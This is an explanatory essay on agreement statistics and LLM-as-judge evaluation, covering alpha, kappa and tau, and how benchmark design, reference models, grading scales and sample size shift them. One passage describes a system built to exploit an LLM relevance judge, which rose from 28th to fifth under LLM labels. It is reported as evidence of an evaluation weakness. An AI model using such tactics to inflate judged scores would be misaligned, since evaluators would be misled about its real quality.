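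Many of the disagreements came from ambiguous queries. "Dog day afternoon meaning", for example, could be about a phrase or a film. An annotator who takes it to be about the film changes which passages count as relevant for every system. This adds noise without favouring any system, unless some retrieve more passages about the film than others.

Some systems did change rank, however, most of all those built on LLMs or trained to imitate them. Some pairs often swapped places despite a large difference in score. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on this popular collection have fitted newer systems to the original annotators' opinions. If so, the original labels favour those systems, and averaging over more queries from the same annotators would not remove the advantage.

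Labels can also be too inaccurate to preserve the ranking of systems. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Ian Soboroff recalls wondering, after reading Voorhees, what would happen if the relevant documents were drawn at random. When they were, the best systems looked like the worst. The best systems succeed partly by finding relevant documents that other systems miss, and they get no credit for that when the labels are random.

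### Forty-two sets of LLM labels

Results for LLM labels are similar. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) notes that earlier studies typically found a tau above 0.85 between system rankings based on human labels and those based on LLM labels, although the LLMs often gave higher grades on average than humans did.

*Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2025) has enough sets of labels to compare agreement on labels with agreement on rankings. Eight teams used LLMs to grade 4,423 query–passage pairs from 25 queries, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). They produced 42 sets of labels, using different models, prompts and ways of combining answers. For each set, the study reports Krippendorff's alpha with the human labels, and Kendall's tau between the rankings of search systems that the LLM and human labels produce. It does not say which difference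 function alpha uses, but alpha is far above Cohen's kappa for the same labels, so the function is presumably ordinal or interval.

Alpha ranges from 0.10 to 0.50 and tau from 0.83 to 0.95. The table shows seven of the sets.

| Set of labels | Alpha | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Olz-gpt4o (highest alpha) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| RMITIR-llama70B | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| h2oloo-zeroshot2 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| NISTRetrieval-instruct2 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
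| prophet-setting2 (highest tau) | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| TREMA-4prompts | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| TREMA-rubric0 (lowest alpha) | 0.10 | 0.83 |

Across all 42 sets, the correlation between alpha and tau is below 0.4, and it drops to about zero without the three sets whose alpha is under 0.2. A very low alpha was thus a sign of a worse ranking, but above that level alpha did not help in choosing a judge. The set with the highest alpha ties for 34th on tau, and the set with the highest tau is 36th on alpha. Rahmani and colleagues plot the two measures against each other and write that a higher alpha generally goes with a better tau, "but with notable variance", which somewhat overstates the relationship.

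TREMA-4prompts shows how this can happen. It graded 2,213 passages "highly relevant", while people gave that grade to 808. Its average grade was 1.46, compared with 0.90 for people. This leniency lowers alpha but hardly affects the order of the systems, because every system benefits from it.

The near-zero correlation may partly reflect the narrow range of tau. With about 30 systems, a difference of 0.02 in tau amounts to only about five pairs of systems switching order, and another 25 queries could easily change that many. Several of the 42 sets come from the same team and model, so they are not all independent tests.

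### Ranking classifiers and chatbots

In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about hate speech. They had three small open-weight LLMs label social media posts as hateful or not, using two English datasets and a Spanish one (DETESTS), and compared the labels with the majority vote of three people. They then tested whether hate-speech classifiers ranked in the same order under the LLM labels as under the human labels.

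| LLM | DETESTS: kappa | Tau | HateXplain: kappa | Tau | MHS: kappa | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemo | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.005 | 0.42 | −0.02 | −0.75 |

Piot and colleagues conclude that LLMs can be useful for comparing classifiers even when they are poor annotators, provided that researchers check the correlation on the dataset they are using. The results for Nemo seem to support this. But Llama's tau is between 0.79 and 0.93 even though its labels are almost unrelated to people's, which suggests that the test was too easy.

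The reason is that the classifiers were not real systems. Piot and colleagues simulated them by taking the human labels and flipping a growing share at random. Suppose an LLM matches the human label on a share a of the posts, and a simulated classifier flips a share p of the human labels. The classifier matches the LLM when neither differs from the human label or when both do, so

share matching the LLM = a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p = a − p(2a − 1)

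If a is above one half, this share falls steadily as p rises. When a is 0.7, the share is 0.70 for a perfect classifier, 0.66 for one that flips 10 per cent of labels and 0.62 for one that flips 20 per cent. Given enough posts, any LLM that is right more than half the time would therefore rank these classifiers correctly by accuracy.

The study ranked the classifiers by F1, a score that combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. The use of F1 probably explains DeepSeek's negative tau. Only about a quarter of the posts in that dataset are hateful, so random flips change more posts from "not hateful" to "hateful" than the reverse, and worse classifiers therefore flag more posts. When the LLM's labels are unrelated to the human ones, flagging more posts raises F1, so the worst classifiers get the highest scores.

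Real classifiers make systematic errors. A classifier that missed the same kinds of hate speech as the LLM would score too high, as chatbot Q does with Judge B. The simulation leaves out this possibility, so it confirms that random errors average out but provides little evidence about how well LLM labels would rank real classifiers.

*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) tests this on real models. The company Sovrano AI had experts grade the answers of six leading LLMs to 413 business tasks, with two experts on each task. When the two experts ranked the six answers directly, their average tau was only 0.34, so they put about two thirds of the pairs of answers in the same order. Their checklists of what a good answer should contain gave a tau of 0.43.

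The overall order of the models was much more stable. Average rank, rubric scores, checklist scores and the share of tasks solved all gave the same order, from Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top to Mistral Large at the bottom. Resampling suggested that 150 tasks would have been enough to establish the order by rubric score. The ten harshest experts and the ten most lenient also produced the same order, though the harshest put the top two models nearly level.

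An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4-Pro, also ranked the six models in the same order but spread their scores more widely. Arnal and colleagues treat this exaggeration as a reason not to replace human experts. It is a good reason to distrust the judge's scores, but it does not affect the ranking. Models with closer scores would have been a harder test, since these six were fairly far apart, with experts counting 57 per cent of tasks as solved by the best and 18 per cent by the worst.

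### Mistakes among the best systems

The strongest objection to relying on a high tau concerns the top of the ranking. Shivani Upadhyay and colleagues compared human labels with those from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts an LLM to grade passages, on 75 search systems from TREC 2024. Tau was 0.89, and they concluded that the LLM labels could replace fully manual ones. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) recomputed tau for smaller groups of the best systems, as ranked by the human labels. The numbers of reversed pairs below are calculated from their taus.

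| Systems compared | Tau | Pairs | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | 2,775 | about 153 |
| Best 60 | 0.84 | 1,770 | about 142 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 190 | about 47 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 105 | about 23 |

Pairs among the best 20 systems make up 7 per cent of all pairs but about 30 per cent of the reversals. The worst 15 systems are involved in more than a third of all pairs but in only about a dozen reversals. The system that ranked first under the LLM labels ranked fifth under the human labels.

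Part of this is noise. The best systems have similar scores, and people labelled only 27 queries, so a second set of human labels would probably have reordered the top as well. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian study of 15 search systems, found that LLM labels gave a tau of 0.79 to 0.87 and swapped several of the top four systems, but the labels of one human annotator moved the third-placed system to ninth. Clarke and Dietz give no comparable figure for two sets of human labels, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop to 0.51 is due to the LLM.

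Their better evidence concerns systematic errors and comes from a system that Clarke's team had entered in the competition. The system used GPT-4o to pick and rank its results so as to exploit automatic grading. It came fifth under the LLM labels and 28th under the human ones. When an LLM wrongly labels a passage relevant, a system like this ranks it high, and a similar LLM judge then makes the same mistake and gives the system credit for it.

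Clarke and Dietz also simulated every system reordering its results using UMBRELA's own labels. Tau fell to 0.63 for the best 60 systems and 0.44 for the best 20. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under the LLM labels but 0.68 to 0.72 under the human ones. This is an extreme case, since developers would rarely have the judge's exact labels, but many use LLMs to order search results. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that LLM judges favour systems that do this and severely underestimate those that don't use LLMs.

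*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) looked for the same weakness in five years of TREC data, with 35 to 100 systems a year and labels from GPT-4. When systems were ranked by a standard score for search results, tau was between 0.80 and 0.90, and average-precision correlation, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was between 0.77 and 0.85. Some systems moved by more than 40 places.

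Otero and colleagues' results are mixed on whether the LLM labels can identify the best systems, although they conclude that the labels can't. Rank-biased overlap, which they set to give most weight to the first few systems, was 0.93 and 0.97 in two of the years but only 0.54 to 0.69 in the other three. The people and GPT-4 also labelled different queries, so some systems may have moved because they did better on one set than on the other. In an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5, reported in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), the best system under the human labels stayed first under the LLM's.

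LLM labels therefore seem good enough to separate strong systems from weak ones. They are riskier for choosing among the top systems, especially when some of those systems use an LLM similar to the judge. Most of these experiments used LLMs from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but they can still make the same mistakes as the systems they judge.

### How the set of models changes tau

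A high tau may depend more on which models the evaluator included than on the judge. Suppose a judge and a group of experts rank five models of similar quality and order five of the ten pairs differently, so tau is 0. If we add some much weaker models, which the judge and the experts both rank below the first five and in the same order, tau rises even though the rankings of the first five haven't changed.

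| Weak models added | Pairs | Reversed pairs | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 45 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 15 | 190 | 5 | 0.95 |

The judge is no better at ordering the five rivals in the last row than in the first. Each weak model only adds easy pairs. If k rivals have a tau of t among themselves, and everyone agrees on where the weak models go, tau for all n models is

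tau = 1 − (1 − t) × k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The same arithmetic applies to two benchmarks. Their rankings of 20 models, from very small ones to the leaders, can have a tau of 0.95 with no agreement on the order of the best five. A low tau among models with similar scores may only mean that the models are about equally good.

This makes a fixed pass mark for tau hard to defend. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* suggests a minimum of 0.9 for replacing human labels with LLM ones. But Sanderson and Soboroff (2007) warned in *Problems with Kendall's Tau* that decisions based on such thresholds are less reliable than researchers had assumed. In the table above, an evaluator could reach the minimum by adding 15 weak models.

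It is better to compute tau for the models someone will choose among and to report how far apart their scores are. Tau between the model rankings from two independent sets of human labels, for the same models and items, shows how much agreement a judge could reasonably reach.

### How the reference model changes tau

The ranking can also depend on how the evaluator turns a judge's decisions into scores. Comparing every pair of models takes many judgments, because 22 models make 231 pairs. Popular benchmarks such as Arena-Hard therefore compare each model with a single reference model and rank the models by how often they beat it.

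*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of reference matters. Five LLM judges compared every pair of answers from 22 models to each of 750 prompts, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The paper then used each model in turn as the only reference and computed tau between the resulting ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers.

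| Judge | Tau, all pairs compared | Tau, best reference | Tau, worst reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

Changing the reference moved tau by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Changing the judge, when all pairs were compared, moved it by 0.18. The choice of reference therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of judge, although evaluators usually give it much less thought. (The best reference beats the full set of comparisons in every row, but this is probably partly luck, since it is the best of 22 attempts.)

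All the taus are fairly low. One likely reason is that the 22 models date from around the same time and many were similar in performance. Another is that the prompts in Arena-Hard differ from those that people enter in Chatbot Arena, so the two rankings don't measure quite the same thing.

The strongest and weakest models made the worst references. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, OpenAI's o3 was the best of the 22 models and the worst reference. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the other models was better. On average, using o3 as the reference separated two models on only 45 per cent of prompts, compared with 61 per cent for o3 Mini, which ranked nearer the middle.

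This loss of information makes it harder to tell similar models apart. If one model is better on 55 per cent of the prompts that separate the two, an evaluator needs about 617 such prompts to detect the difference reliably. With o3 as the reference, getting that many would take about 1,370 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs when there are only two or three models, since this takes no more comparisons than using an outside reference. For a longer leaderboard, they suggest choosing a reference from the middle of the group and testing it on a few prompts to see how often it separates the other models. The reference has to change as the group does, because a model in the middle of a mixed group may lose nearly every comparison with the leaders.

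## What a value of 0.89 means in numbers

Two annotators with an agreement of 0.89 may differ on nearly half of the items or on one in a hundred, depending on the coefficient and the data. Here are five cases, with the working below.

| Coefficient | Data | What 0.89 means |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal alpha | Five-point scale, every rating equally common | Two annotators can differ by one point on 44 per cent of items |
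| Alpha | Yes-or-no labels, both equally common | The labels differ on 5.5 per cent of items |
| Alpha | Yes-or-no labels, one of them covering 5 per cent of cases | The labels differ on about 1 per cent of items |
| Tau | Two rankings of nine models | 2 of the 36 pairs are in opposite orders |
| Rho | Two rankings of many models | Between 4 and 23 per cent of pairs are in opposite orders |

### 0.89 as an alpha

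An alpha of 0.89 means that observed disagreement is 11 per cent of expected disagreement. To turn this into a number of items, we need to know the expected disagreement.

Suppose two annotators rate many answers for harm from 1 to 5 and use all five ratings equally often. Ordinal alpha then equals interval alpha, so we can work with squared differences in points. Two random ratings can combine in 25 equally likely ways. In 5 of these they match, in 8 they differ by one point, in 6 by two, in 4 by three and in 2 by four. The average squared difference is

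(8 × 1 + 6 × 4 + 4 × 9 + 2 × 16) / 25 = 4

Observed disagreement is 11 per cent of the expected disagreement of 4, or 0.44. An item with a one-point difference contributes 1, so if the annotators never differ by more than one point, they differ on 44 per cent of items. Random ratings would differ on 80 per cent of items, so nominal alpha for the same ratings is 1 − 0.44/0.80 = 0.45.

Fewer but larger disagreements can produce the same ordinal alpha.

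| Size of every disagreement | Share of items | Ordinal alpha | Nominal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 44% | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 2 points | 11% | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 4 points | 2.75% | 0.89 | 0.97 |

The difference matters to an evaluator who blocks every answer rated 4 or higher. In the first row, if the disagreements are split equally between 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, only the quarter between 3 and 4 affect blocking. The annotators then disagree about blocking 11 per cent of the answers, and alpha for that decision is 0.77. In the last row, every disagreement affects blocking, but there are so few that alpha for that decision is 0.94.

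When ratings are lopsided, ordinal alpha can be even higher although the annotators never agree on the worst answers. Suppose the earlier set of 1,000 harm ratings, with 700 ratings of 1, 150 of 2, 80 of 3, 40 of 4 and 30 of 5, came from two annotators who rated the same 500 answers. They agreed on all but 30, and on each of those one gave a 5 and the other a 2. No answer received two 5s, yet ordinal alpha is 0.98, because 2 and 5 are only 210 places apart in the pool of 1,000. Interval alpha for the same ratings is 0.73. An evaluator who cares about extreme harm should therefore check how often the annotators agree on the top rating, even when ordinal alpha is high.

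For yes-or-no labels, expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one label. If both labels are equally common, this is 0.5, and an alpha of 0.89 means that observed disagreement is 11 per cent of 0.5, or 0.055. If 5 per cent of the labels are "harmful", expected disagreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the same alpha means that observed disagreement is about 0.01.

The second pair of annotators, who rarely use the label "harmful", disagree on far fewer answers than the first pair, who use both labels equally often. But the second pair agree less about which answers are harmful. Of the answers that at least one annotator in the pair calls harmful, they agree on 81 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for the first pair.

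### 0.89 as a rank correlation

A tau of 0.89 means that two rankings put 94.5 per cent of the pairs in the same order and reverse 5.5 per cent. Nine models form 36 pairs, so two reversed pairs give a tau of 34/36 − 2/36 = 0.889.

Those two reversals could be two separate swaps of neighbours, or one model overtaking two others. Rho is 0.97 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. The footrule is 4 in both, out of a maximum of 40, so the normalised footrule is 0.10. A normalised footrule of 0.89 would be much worse than chance, since random rankings average about two thirds.

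A rho of 0.89 is much less informative about pairs. Two inequalities from the early 1950s, the first by Daniels and the second by Durbin and Stuart, limit how far tau and rho can diverge in long rankings without ties:

3 × tau − 2 × rho is between −1 and 1

rho ≤ 1 − (1 − tau)²/2

With rho at 0.89, the first inequality gives 3 × tau ≤ 2.78, so tau is at most 0.93. The second gives (1 − tau)² ≤ 0.22, so tau is at least 0.53. Schreyer, Paulin and Trutschnig (2015), in *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho*, proved that the second inequality is slightly looser than necessary at all but a few isolated points. Their exact formula raises the minimum tau to 0.54.

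Two rankings of 100 models come close to these limits.

| Change to a ranking of 100 models | Rho | Tau | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the last two models to the top | 0.88 | 0.92 | 4% |
| Split the ranking into four groups of 25 and reverse the order within each | 0.88 | 0.52 | 24% |

In the second row, anyone choosing between two models from the same group would always pick the wrong one. This barely lowers rho because the models in a group are close together in the ranking.

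Real rankings are usually somewhere in between. If the two sets of scores follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation r, then

rho = (6/π) × arcsin(r/2)

tau = (2/π) × arcsin(r)

A rho of 0.89 gives r = 0.899 and a tau of 0.71, so about 14 per cent of pairs are reversed, which is close to the result of the earlier comparison of code models. A judge with a rho of 0.89 therefore typically reverses two to three times as many pairs as a judge with a tau of 0.89.

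### Thresholds and the cost of error

The best-known thresholds for alpha come from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the manual for the text-analysis program ATLAS.ti, summarises the advice in the 2019 edition. Researchers should aim for an alpha of 1, can usually rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, and should reject data below 0.667. Values in between support only tentative conclusions.

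The thresholds of 0.8 and 0.667 began as a working rule in a 1969 study of violence on American television. Krippendorff and three colleagues reported variables with an alpha above 0.8 and drew only cautious conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8.

Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed the usual verbal labels for kappa in 1977: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Hughes applies nearly the same labels to alpha but advises that a suitable threshold may depend on the context. By these labels, the two annotators are in "almost perfect" agreement, although they differ on 44 per cent of answers.

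Krippendorff thinks the minimum acceptable alpha should depend on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. ATLAS.ti, following him, recommends stricter criteria if the results could endanger someone's life. Hayes and Krippendorff add that it is irrelevant whether alpha is significantly above zero, because researchers need to know whether the remaining unreliability is tolerable.

An evaluator can convert alpha into an error rate. The values in the next table hold if the two yes-or-no labels are equally common and the annotators make mistakes independently and equally often.

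| Alpha | Labels that differ | Mistakes by each annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.667 | 16.7% | 9.2% |
| 0.80 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 0.89 | 5.5% | 2.8% |

If one annotator labels 10,000 answers, raising alpha from 0.80 to 0.89 prevents about 245 mistakes. If each mistake costs $20 to fix, better instructions or training that achieve this are worth up to about $4,900. A team that only wants to know whether a new model is less harmful than the old one might not need the improvement, because random mistakes partly average out. If annotators make the same mistakes, the true error rates are higher than those in the table, because shared mistakes don't cause disagreements.

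### What changes the value when the annotators stay the same

Under Hughes's statistical model, an interval alpha of 0.89 means that differences between items account for 0.89 of the variance in ratings and the annotators' errors for the other 0.11. Now suppose the same annotators rate a new set of answers that are half as spread out in harmfulness. Halving the spread divides the variance between items by four, while the annotators' errors stay the same size:

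alpha = 0.2225 / (0.2225 + 0.11) = 0.67

The annotators are as accurate as before, but alpha has fallen from well above Krippendorff's upper threshold to about his lower one. If the answers were instead twice as spread out as they were originally, alpha would be 0.97. So an evaluator could raise alpha by adding answers that are obviously harmless or obviously dreadful. Ordinal alpha behaves similarly, although its distances also change with the ratings.

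In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six LLMs scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The study compared the average human score for each item with the average LLM score, using an intraclass correlation that counts offsets as disagreement. The table shows the results on a scale from 0 to 5, with the average gap between the human and LLM averages converted into points.

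| Benchmark | Intraclass correlation | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.51 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.48 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.65 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.50 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.79 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.43 |

MT-Bench has the lowest correlation but also the smallest gap between LLM and human scores, including when compared with MoralChoice, where the correlation is 0.89. The most likely explanation is that the MT-Bench answers were similar in quality, so even a small gap was large compared with the differences between them. The correlation is more useful for telling good answers from better ones, although the gap is more useful when scores need to be accurate to half a point.

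Combining different kinds of items widens their spread and can hide weak results on individual benchmarks. The correlation between the human and LLM averages is 0.853 across all 150 items, but below 0.6 on half of the benchmarks. Li and colleagues call this effect a "reliability illusion" when it affects agreement among the LLMs. The average of the six LLMs had a reliability of 0.944 across all items, but only 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval.

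### One annotator or the average of several

Averaging also raises the value. The average of k annotators has only 1/k of one annotator's error variance, provided that their errors are independent. If the average of five annotators has a reliability of 0.89, the error variance of the average is 0.11, so that of one annotator is 5 × 0.11 = 0.55. The reliability of one annotator is then

0.89 / (0.89 + 0.55) = 0.62

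This is the Spearman–Brown formula. When the average of k annotators has a reliability of R, it gives a single annotator's reliability as R/(k − (k − 1)R).

| Annotators in the average | Reliability of the average | Reliability of one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

Readers can easily confuse the reliability of a panel's average rating with that of a single judge. Li and colleagues report a reliability of 0.957 for their human panel on the scale from 0 to 5, but this is for the average of twelve people and implies about 0.65 for one person. The LLMs' 0.573 on SummEval is for an average of six and implies about 0.18 for a single LLM. The single-judge figure is the relevant one for an evaluator who plans to use one LLM judge.

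Agreement between the LLMs and the people shows the same effect. The average of the six LLMs had a correlation of 0.853 with the human average, but the correlations for individual LLMs ranged from 0.596 (Mistral) to 0.816 (GPT-4o).

### The effect of the grading scale

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether the range of the scale matters. The students and LLMs scored the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The students used the three scales in separate sessions, at least about a week apart for the same material. Raters could give fractional scores, so 3.7 out of 5 could record the same judgment as 74 out of 100.

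| Scale | Correlation between human and LLM averages | Average gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Multiplying every score by two or twenty would not change the correlation, so either the people or the LLMs must have used the scales differently. Li and colleagues conclude that agreement is highest on the 0–5 scale. That was true on four of the six benchmarks, but 0–100 was best for STS-B and 0–10 for MT-Bench. With 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences are probably due to chance. The result is stronger evidence for using the same scale when comparing two judges than for 0–5 being the best scale for every task.

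### Sampling error

An alpha computed from a sample of items is an estimate. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, ordinal alpha was 0.7598 for 40 articles, and another 40 would have given a somewhat different value. Hayes and Krippendorff estimated this variation with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data already collected.

The 159 ratings form 239 pairs in which two people rated the same article. A program draws 239 pairs at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and computes alpha for the new sample. It does this 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of these alphas run from 0.7078 to 0.8078, which is the 95 per cent confidence interval. About 95 per cent of the alphas are below 0.8 and about 1 per cent are below 0.7. Hayes and Krippendorff conclude that using the data would be a serious problem if the research required an alpha of 0.8, but a low risk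 if it required 0.7.

This method wrongly treats pairs from the same article as separate evidence. Four ratings of an article make six pairs, but each rating is in three of them, and an ambiguous article produces disagreement in several pairs at once. Hughes instead resamples whole articles, keeping all the ratings of an article together. In Hughes's simulations, the nominal 95 per cent intervals produced by drawing pairs were so narrow that they contained the true value only 74 per cent of the time.

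For the newspaper data, Hughes's method gives a standard error of about 0.04 and an interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.84, which is about 50% wider than the published interval.

| | Resampling pairs (published) | Resampling articles (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent interval | 0.71 to 0.81 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
| Probability that alpha is below 0.8 | 95% | 84% |
| Probability that alpha is below 0.7 | 1% | 7% |

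The raters differed by two steps on three articles, which contribute 27 per cent of the observed disagreement. Alpha therefore depends heavily on how many such articles a sample contains, and resampling pairs understates this effect.

Even the wider interval leaves out some uncertainty. Hughes's method keeps expected disagreement fixed, so the interval applies to articles as varied as these 40. It also keeps the same five raters. An evaluator who will hire new annotators needs to know how much alpha varies between groups of annotators, which resampling items can't measure.

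When two annotators give yes-or-no labels to 100 items and both labels are equally common, an alpha of 0.89 corresponds to five or six disagreements, with a rough confidence interval of 0.80 to 0.98. With 1,000 items, the interval narrows to about 0.86 to 0.92. Rare labels require many more items. If about 5 of 100 answers are harmful, a single disagreement gives an alpha of about 0.89, and a second lowers it to about 0.79.

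### Forty-six models with overlapping intervals

Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, used Krippendorff's thresholds to sort LLMs. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to help write 150 imitation interviews with refugees, and two experienced people labeled the main need in each one, such as food or physical safety. The two labelers disagreed on eight interviews, which gave a nominal alpha of 0.938, and a lead researcher settled the disagreements. The researchers then compared 46 LLM configurations with the final labels. They classed the 32 with an alpha of at least 0.80 as "reliable", six as "tentative" and eight as "unreliable".

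The alphas in the reliable group run from 0.807 to 0.922. Marston and colleagues note that most of the 95 per cent intervals in this group overlap, and infer that alpha can't separate most pairs of models. Converting the alphas into numbers of disagreements shows why. The conversion is rough and uses an expected disagreement of about 0.86, which the human figures imply.

| Model | Alpha | Approximate disagreements in 150 interviews | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
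|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (medium reasoning) | 0.922 | 10 | 0.88 to 0.97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.890 | 14 | 0.84 to 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 0.807 | 25 | 0.74 to 0.88 |

The best model and one with an alpha of 0.89 differ by four interviews. The interval for the last model extends well below 0.80, so whether it counts as reliable depends partly on chance.

But overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two models differ. The intervals of the first and last models just touch, but both models labelled the same interviews, so an evaluator can compare them interview by interview. Even if they never made the same mistake, a split of 25 mistakes to 10 would be unlikely between equally good models (p is about 0.02). If they shared some mistakes, the evidence would be stronger. This calculation applies to two models chosen in advance, and picking the best and worst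 of 32 after seeing the results requires a stricter test.

Alpha also did not reflect a practical difference between o4-mini with high reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash. Their values were nearly the same (0.888 for o4-mini), but 7.2 per cent of o4-mini's responses were unusable, for example because they were blank or named several needs, compared with 0.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Alpha skips missing labels, so these failures lowered o4-mini's value little or not at all. Counting all responses, o4-mini gave the correct label 82 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 90 per cent, so any alpha for an LLM should be reported with the share of missing labels.

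### Testing whether an LLM can replace a human annotator

An evaluator deciding whether to replace a person with an LLM needs to know how the LLM compares with people more than whether it passes a fixed threshold. An alpha of 0.89 would be disappointing if people reached 0.95, and suspiciously high if they reached only 0.60. An equivalence test can show whether the LLM is close enough to people. The evaluator sets a margin, which is the largest acceptable difference, and the test assumes the real difference is at least that large unless the data show it is smaller. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small sample can miss a large one.

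In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to alpha. They compute alpha for a group of people, replace one person at a time with GPT-4o mini, and test whether the average alpha stays within the margin. They base the margin on the difference in alpha between two groups of people. As a control, they also replace people's labels with random ones.

| | Film ratings (MovieLens) | Truth of political statements (PolitiFact) |
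|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the LLM | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| p-value for the LLM | 0.004 | 0.155 |

The LLM passed on film ratings and failed on political statements. He et al. attribute this to the tasks, since judging whether a statement is true takes knowledge and evidence, while film ratings follow widely shared opinions. The test gives little support for this explanation, though it may be right. On PolitiFact, replacing a person with the LLM changed alpha by only 0.002. Random labels also failed, but their p-value of 0.092 was closer to passing than the LLM's.

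One reason is that a single replacement has little effect in a large group. He and colleagues show that the change in alpha shrinks in proportion to the number of annotators. The groups had 19 people for films and 43 for political statements. On PolitiFact, even random labels lowered alpha by only 0.008, well inside the average margin. The margin was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.030 over ten repetitions. If two groups of people have nearly the same alpha, the margin is close to zero and hardly anything can pass.

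Another problem with the p-values is that the test counts each bootstrap sample as a new observation, so drawing more samples can make a result more significant without any new annotations. On the film ratings, p-values tended to fall as the number of bootstrap samples rose.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) avoids the first problem by comparing the LLM with each person directly. The test leaves out one person at a time and checks, item by item, whether the LLM or that person is closer to the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both. The LLM "wins" against a person if the share of items on which it does at least as well is significantly above the person's share minus an allowance. It passes if it wins against at least half of the people. The test needs at least three annotators, and 50 to 100 items are often enough.

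The allowance reflects how much cheaper an LLM is than a human annotator. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, so an LLM can pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it would replace. If an expert does at least as well as the LLM on 85 per cent of items and the LLM does at least as well as the expert on 75 per cent, the 10-point gap is within the 20-point allowance for experts. This is a reasonable way to account for cost, as long as the evaluator also considers the harm mistakes could do. Experts are expensive, which justifies a large allowance, but the tasks that need them are often those where mistakes do the most harm.

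Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs on ten datasets. On nine, at least one LLM passed with at least one prompting method. None passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations. On images of skin lesions, all the LLMs tested passed on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. An LLM could therefore pass overall but fail on the feature that matters most.

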